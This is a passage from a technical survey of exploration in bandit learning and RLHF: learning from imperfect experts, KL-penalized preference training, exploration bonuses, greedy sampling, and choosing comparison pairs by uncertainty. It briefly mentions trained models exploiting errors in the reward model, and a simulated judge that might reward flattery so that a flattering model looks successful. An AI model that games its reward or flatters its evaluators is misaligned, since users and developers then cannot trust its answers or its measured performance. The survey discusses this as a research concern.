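Seraj and colleagues suggest that a poor expert's random recommendations make the learner explore more. This is plausible for a data set with so many labels, but they didn't test it separately, for example by adding random choices without an expert. The expert's accuracy made almost no difference on the other two data sets. They also chose the best threshold and expert accuracy before comparing their method with others, which favours their method.

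An expert who makes random mistakes may help a learner explore, but one who keeps recommending the same wrong arm would not. Neither Su and colleagues nor Seraj and colleagues tested that kind of expert.

### Correcting a consistently wrong expert

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that predicts a number and can buy an expert's prediction to improve its own. The learner discovers the expert's consistent errors and corrects them.

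For example, suppose a forecaster predicts temperatures that are always 3 degrees too high, apart from random errors with an average square of 1. The forecast's average squared error is then 10. If the learner's own average squared error is 6 and the fee is 2, the learner does better without the forecast. But if the learner can subtract the extra 3 degrees, the forecast's average squared error falls to 1. Adding the fee gives a total of 3, so buying the forecast is now better.

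The learner can fail in the same way as the greedy strategy. At first it corrects the expert's answers poorly, so asking the expert doesn't seem worthwhile. If it then stops asking, it never learns the right correction. Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, avoids this by enlarging its confidence bonus to allow for the errors it makes while learning the correction. Under the paper's assumptions, regret grows no faster than about √T × ln T. On four test data sets, the algorithm had lower total costs than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

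The learner can correct the expert because it sees the actual outcome after every round, whether or not it asked. For example, a weather forecaster's errors become visible the next day. The writing assistant could correct an expert this way only if it always found out whether an email got the desired answer.

### Learning a rater's competence from old data

A company often has old preference data before its learner starts. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses such data to give the learner a better prior. How much weight the data should get depends on the rater's competence.

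Suppose a rater compared drafts in styles A and C 20 times and preferred A in 12 of them. If the learner started with even odds and correctly assumes that the rater picks the better style 60% of the time, the odds in favour of A are now 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. If it wrongly assumes that the rater is right 90% of the time, the odds are 9⁴, or more than 6,500 to 1, and it would need a lot of new feedback to reverse its conclusion.

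Agnihotri and colleagues describe a rater's competence with two numbers. *Deliberateness*, β, is the Boltzmann rationality, which measures how consistently raters follow their own opinions. *Knowledgeability*, λ, measures how close those opinions are to the true rewards. A single rationality parameter can't describe a rater with a high β and a low λ, who consistently applies the wrong standard.

warmPref-PS uses the old comparisons to update its prior, then runs a form of Thompson sampling on new numerical scores. It doesn't use UCB because the confidence sets would be impractical to calculate. In simulations with ten arms and 100 rounds, as few as five old comparisons from a mediocre rater cut regret by 25% to 50%. The proven bound on regret is weaker than the simulation results, because it includes a term proportional to the number of rounds that becomes small only with a large set of old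 data.

The learner can estimate β from the old data by choosing the value that makes the recorded preferences most probable. It can also measure how varied the options in the data are and treat less variety as a sign of a more deliberate rater. This second method makes sense only if the rater influenced which options appear in the data, because if someone else chose the pairs at random, their variety does not depend on the rater.

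Regret was higher with either estimate than with the true β, but still lower than without the old data. But Agnihotri and colleagues set λ to 10,000 in this test, so the rater knew the true rewards almost perfectly. The test therefore doesn't show whether a learner can recognize a rater who is consistently wrong. The learner can't tell from the old comparisons alone, because such a rater's answers look just as orderly as a good rater's. It can tell from the new scores if they are accurate and it hasn't started with too much confidence in the old ratings.

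## Does training language models on human preferences need UCB-style exploration?

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). RLHF doesn't always need a confidence bonus. The training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and when the penalty is strong, the randomness in the model's answers provides enough exploration. A bonus is more useful when the penalty is weak and the starting model rarely gives good answers.

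### Preference training as a bandit problem

RLHF is a contextual dueling bandit problem. The prompt is the context, the possible answers are the arms, and a person says which of two answers is better. A language model can write far too many answers for the learner to try each one once, as UCB1 does. The learner therefore fits a *reward model*, which predicts a score for any answer to any prompt. To fit it, the learner usually assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

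The next step is to adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores. Pursuing the score alone is risky because the reward model can be badly wrong about unfamiliar answers. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, list the common results as exploitation of errors in the reward, a loss of variety and made-up text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, the trained model should maximize

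average reward − (1/η) × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ gives the starting model's probability of each answer, π gives the trained model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A small η means a strong penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

π(a) = π₀(a) × e^(η × R(a)) / Z

Here R(a) is the reward of answer a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. So training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(η × reward) and rescales the results.

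Suppose the writing assistant is a language model that initially writes 20% of its drafts in style A, 50% in B and 30% in C. If each style's reward is its true success rate (0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C), the ideal models are as follows.

| Style | Starting model | Ideal model, η = 2 | Ideal model, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 29% | 71% |
| B | 50% | 48% | 24% |
| C | 30% | 24% | 5% |

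(One column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The penalty also changes what regret means, because researchers compare the learner with the ideal penalized model instead of with a player who always pulls the best arm. With η = 10, the ideal model satisfies the user 63.6% of the time, compared with 70% for always using style A. With η = 2, the figure falls to 53.4%, about the same as choosing styles at random. A learner can therefore have no regret in this sense and still earn less true reward on average in every round than it would by using style A, so the regret bounds in this section aren't directly comparable with UCB1's.

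### The case for a bonus

Most RLHF systems explore only through the randomness of the model's answers, which can fail if the best answers are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. With η = 2, even the ideal model gives the rewarded answer only about 7 times in 10,000, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing by the penalized measure. With η = 10, the ideal model gives it 69% of the time, but a learner relying on chance needs about 10,000 samples on average to see it once.

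Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, describe two ways in which earlier theoretical work added optimism. One is to add a bonus to the estimated reward before calculating the new model. When the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, φ, the bonus is

α √((φ − φ̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (φ − φ̄))

where α sets the level of caution, φ̄ is the average of the features over the starting model's answers, and V adds up the feature differences in past comparisons. This is linear UCB's bonus with a difference in place of the features themselves, because comparisons only provide information about differences. The bonus enters the exponent, so its effect depends on the penalty. A bonus of 0.2 multiplies an answer's weight by 1.5 when η = 2 and by 7.4 when η = 10.

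The other way is to choose only the second answer optimistically. For example, the learner can draw it from a model chosen to make the difference between the two answers as uncertain as possible.

Both methods need to measure how much the reward functions that fit the data still differ. This is easy to calculate for a weighted sum but takes far more computation for a large neural network. Researchers have therefore looked for a bonus that they can add to the reward model's training objective without measuring this uncertainty directly.

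### Bonuses that don't produce optimism

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that a common design for an exploration bonus doesn't work as intended. In this design, the reward model is trained both to fit people's choices and to make the best achievable penalized reward as high as possible. This is meant to make it give high scores to answers nobody has judged yet, because no data contradict those scores.

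However, the reward model can also raise the bonus by adding the same amount to every answer's score. If it adds 0.1 to all three writing styles, the best achievable reward rises by 0.1, but the differences between the styles stay the same, and so does the trained assistant. Li and colleagues prove that with the usual KL penalty, training with this bonus leads to the same set of models as training without it. With several other penalties, the bonus discourages exploration by pushing the model back towards its starting point.

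This flaw in the theory doesn't mean the published methods were useless. Their programmers used approximations that changed the formula, and Li and colleagues show that several of these practical versions do encourage exploration.

Their own proposal, the General Exploratory Bonus, covers these versions as special cases. It has to raise an answer's probability more, or lower it less, if earlier models rarely gave that answer. In practice, they use the starting model to decide which answers are rare. One of the simplest versions for the KL penalty is

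bonus = −Σ π₀(a) × π(a)

where the sum runs over all answers. The bonus discourages each answer in proportion to its starting probability. In the writing example, the downward push is 0.5 for style B and 0.2 for style A, so the bonus moves some probability from B to A.

Rarity is only a rough substitute for uncertainty. People may have already judged a rare answer many times and disliked it. UCB1's bonus for that answer would have shrunk, but a bonus based on rarity stays the same because the starting model's probabilities don't change.

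Li and colleagues tested three versions on two language models with seven to eight billion parameters, using another model to supply the preferences. With the KL penalty, the trained Mistral model's answers beat the untrained model's 78.4% of the time without a bonus and 79.7% to 81.0% of the time with the new bonuses. The trained Llama model's answers won 73.1% of the time without a bonus and 74.3% to 75.0% with the new ones. The flawed bonus gave exactly the same results as no bonus, as the theory predicts.

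The gains were larger when good answers were hard to find. In another test, the researchers removed all math training problems that the starting model could solve within two attempts, and used an automatic checker to supply the labels. On three sets of test problems, the share solved within 16 attempts averaged 57% without a bonus and 62% to 63% with one. This supports the argument for exploration, although correct math answers are much easier to recognize than good emails.

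### Why the plain estimate can be enough

Wu and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't need optimism. In each round, their algorithm takes one answer from the current model and one from the starting model, and collects a judgment of which is better. It then finds the reward function that best fits all the choices so far and calculates the new model directly from it. They call this *greedy sampling* because it adds no exploration bonus to the estimated reward.

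The greedy strategy failed in ordinary bandit problems because one unlucky reward could make the learner abandon the best arm permanently. The penalty prevents this. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^η from its starting value. With η = 2, that factor is 7.4, so an assistant that starts with 20% of its drafts in style A will always write at least 2.7% of them in that style, however bad its estimates are, and will keep getting evidence about it.

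The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in estimated reward. In an ordinary bandit problem, a tiny error can make the learner choose the wrong arm and lose the full difference in reward between the arms. With the penalty, a tiny error only shifts the probabilities slightly. Suppose η is 10 and the assistant underestimates style A's reward by 0.1. The loss is about 0.012 per round, including the change in the penalty. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, halving the error cuts the loss to roughly a quarter, or about 0.003.

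This is why regret can be logarithmic. Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√t after t rounds, so their squares shrink as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds grows as ln T. Wu and colleagues prove that regret is at most of the order of

e^η × d × ln(N × T / δ)

where N is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The *eluder dimension*, d, measures roughly how often a new answer can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. For a weighted sum of features, it is close to the number of features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

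The factor e^η is 7.4 when η = 2 and about 22,000 when η = 10. A larger η means a weaker penalty, which lets the model almost stop producing an answer. With η = 10, style A could fall from 20% of drafts to about one in 110,000. In general, the exponent is η multiplied by the range of the rewards, so scoring answers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 has the same effect as making η ten times as large.

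The full constant is even larger. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) traces it through the Bradley–Terry proof and gets η × e^(2η), which is about 109 for η = 2 and 4.9 billion for η = 10. At η = 10, the limit is far above any regret the learner could have in a million rounds. Greedy sampling may still do well with such a weak penalty, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

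The algorithm also does some exploration automatically, because the second answer always comes from the starting model, which uses style A 20% of the time regardless of what the algorithm has learned. The regret formula counts only the first answer. This is reasonable if paid annotators make the comparisons, but users of a real product would also have to read the starting model's answers.

In simulations with six answers and η = 1, greedy sampling and optimism learned at about the same rate, though greedy sampling had slightly higher regret. This was an easy test for greedy sampling, because with η = 1 no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of 2.7.

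### Strong and weak penalties

Wang and colleagues compare the two approaches directly. They first study a learner that gives one answer per round and sees a score for it, so it can't use a second answer to explore. They prove a limit for greedy sampling that doesn't depend on the eluder dimension. Both methods' limits contain the factor η × ln(N × T / δ), which is multiplied by e^(2η) × ln T for greedy sampling and by d for the UCB method.

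Ignoring constants, greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee if d exceeds e^(2η) × ln T. For 10,000 rounds, that threshold is about 25 when η = 0.5, 500 when η = 2 and 4.5 billion when η = 10. When the penalty is extremely weak, the problem is almost an ordinary bandit problem, and UCB's regret is at most on the order of √(d × T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The comparison is much the same for learners that see only Bradley–Terry choices.

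The simulation had three prompts, three answers and 5,000 rounds, with η ranging from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than UCB for small and moderate values of η, and UCB did better for large ones. The problem had only five possible reward functions, which makes it tiny compared with training a language model, so the value of η at which UCB began to do better can't be used to choose between the two methods in practice.

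Greedy sampling doesn't require people to have a consistent ranking. If preferences form a cycle, the ideal model is one that no other model can beat once the penalties are included, much like the von Neumann winner. Wu and colleagues (2025) prove logarithmic regret in this case too. Lee and colleagues obtain a similar result for any penalty that is *strongly convex*, meaning that it always curves upwards by at least a minimum amount. Their limit on regret has no factor of e^η, but it grows with (ln T)² and the fourth power of the number of features, and it assumes that the answers vary enough to provide information about every feature.

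*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also extends the theory to other penalties, but its guarantees are for two different algorithms. The first uses an optimistic bonus and has proven logarithmic regret. The second samples more often the answers whose probabilities would change most if the estimated reward changed slightly. It doesn't require calculating a bonus, and the resulting model's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T in long runs. The second method did best in simulations with ten answers. Greedy sampling was competitive, but the paper gives no guarantee for it.

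### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

A developer who pays annotators may care more about the number of labels than about regret. Showing annotators bad answers doesn't matter as long as the final model is good. The learner can then choose the pairs of answers it will learn the most from.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found that choosing pairs with a form of Thompson sampling greatly reduced the number of questions needed. That work improved only the reward model and left the language model fixed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, updated both. The researchers compared four methods by training a nine-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt.

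| Method | Which model writes the answers | How the method picks a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | At random |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online | A model updated after every 64 choices | At random from 16 answers |
| Information-directed | A model updated after every 64 choices | The most informative pair among 16 answers |

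The last method finds the most informative pair using a reward model with 100 small networks attached, each of which makes its own prediction. For every pair, it calculates each network's probability that the first answer wins, then picks the pair for which these probabilities vary most. Suppose three networks give probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% for one pair, and all three give 50% for another. The first pair is the one worth asking about. The second is also hard to predict, but every network already rates it a toss-up, so a label for it would be mostly noise. The method also tends to avoid lopsided pairs, because the probabilities vary little when they are all about 99%.

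This method can select two poor answers for comparison if it is unclear which is worse, so it isn't a UCB rule, which would select an option that might be the best. However, the current language model writes all 16 candidates, so their quality should rise as training proceeds.

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method with 200,000. Exploration doesn't account for all of this tenfold reduction, because the two methods also differ in how often they update the language model. The fairest test of exploration compares the information-directed method with the online method, which updates just as often but picks pairs at random. The information-directed method did better, but Asghari and colleagues show this only as curves and give a numerical reduction only for the combined changes. All three alternatives did much better than the offline method,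 so collecting labels on newer answers clearly helped.

With frequent updates, online training tended to improve the model for a while and then ruin it. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive amount, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. Both online methods used the nudge, so it contributes to the saving over offline training but doesn't explain the difference between the two online methods.

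Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million labels would match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold saving. They fitted a curve to each method's results and extended it, in the offline case to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested. They assume that both methods keep improving in the same way and eventually win every comparison, so the thousandfold figure is much less certain than the tenfold one.

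### When uncertain pairs make poor training data

Another large comparison found less support for using uncertainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and tested different rules for choosing two answers to compare. They used the chosen pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to train a language model by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The table shows the improvement in average benchmark scores, which run from 0 to 1.

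| Rule for choosing the pair | Language model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB, a dueling-bandit rule | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One small and one large model from the same family | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For DPO, the uncertainty rule and both dueling-bandit rules did worse than random choice. The dueling-bandit rules found good answers, but then compared one good answer with another. Such pairs give DPO little to learn from, since it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

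DeltaUCB instead picks the pair with the highest optimistic probability that one answer beats the other, using the upper confidence bound of the first answer's reward and the lower confidence bound of the second's. Suppose the confidence intervals for the rewards of three answers are 0.6 to 0.9, 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.3. A learner trying to minimize regret would compare the first two. DeltaUCB compares the first and third, because their rewards could differ by as much as 0.8.

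This need not contradict the earlier result that lopsided comparisons teach little, because that result concerns a learner estimating how much better one option is than another. DPO also benefits from clear examples of what to do and what to avoid. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large differences make the labels less noisy.

The ranking also depends on the training method. With two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did remarkably well given plenty of data, although DeltaUCB remained among the best and needed far fewer labels. Pairing a small model with a large one worked well with DPO but much worse with the alternatives.

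Asghari and colleagues' finding could still hold despite the poor result for uncertainty. They took answers from the model they were training and used a reward model to update it after every batch. Melikidze and colleagues chose from a fixed collection of other models' answers and trained the final model afterwards. The two studies suggest that the best rule for choosing pairs depends on how the training method uses them.

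### What simulated choices leave out

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real people's feedback made the "human" choices in Asghari and colleagues' experiment. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn its scores into random choices. They argue that this model is much larger than the one being trained, so its choices are complex enough to make the results more likely to carry over to people.

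That is a reasonable argument about complex tastes, but the simulated trainer was also more consistent than people are. Its standards didn't drift, other people's opinions didn't influence it, and its judgement of each pair didn't depend on the pair before. The same simulator also scored the final models, so if it favoured flattering answers, a model that learned to flatter would have looked like a success. Melikidze and colleagues also used a language model as the judge.

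Real people might also make more mistakes on the pairs that an algorithm finds most informative, for example when a pair contains two long and different arguments. If people gave the wrong answer an extra 20% of the time on those pairs but not on random ones, the learner would need about 2.8 times as many labels, and a tenfold saving would shrink to less than fourfold.

Recorded choices partly make up for the limits of simulators, since real-world data can contain errors that a simulator lacks. But the labels already exist, so they can't show how people would react to the pairs that the algorithm chooses. Results are also mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes an objective for choosing pairs, with a guarantee on the number of labels, and a simpler practical rule that picks uncertain pairs. It reports consistent improvements over existing methods on real-world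 preference data and synthetic data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, however, found no advantage over random questions on crowdsourced data.

Better exploration doesn't correct a bias that affects every label, but the penalty offers some protection. Suppose compliments again make style C appear to satisfy the user 76% of the time, and the reward model learns this figure. The starting model satisfies the user 51% of the time. Training lowers this to 50.7% with η = 2 and to 48.2% with η = 10, while a UCB learner that settled on style C would satisfy the user only 40% of the time. With accurate feedback, the same two settings would raise the rate to 53.4% and 63.6%. A weaker penalty (larger η) therefore increases both the gain from accurate feedback and the loss from biased feedback, and the developer has to choose η without knowing which kind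 the trainers are giving.
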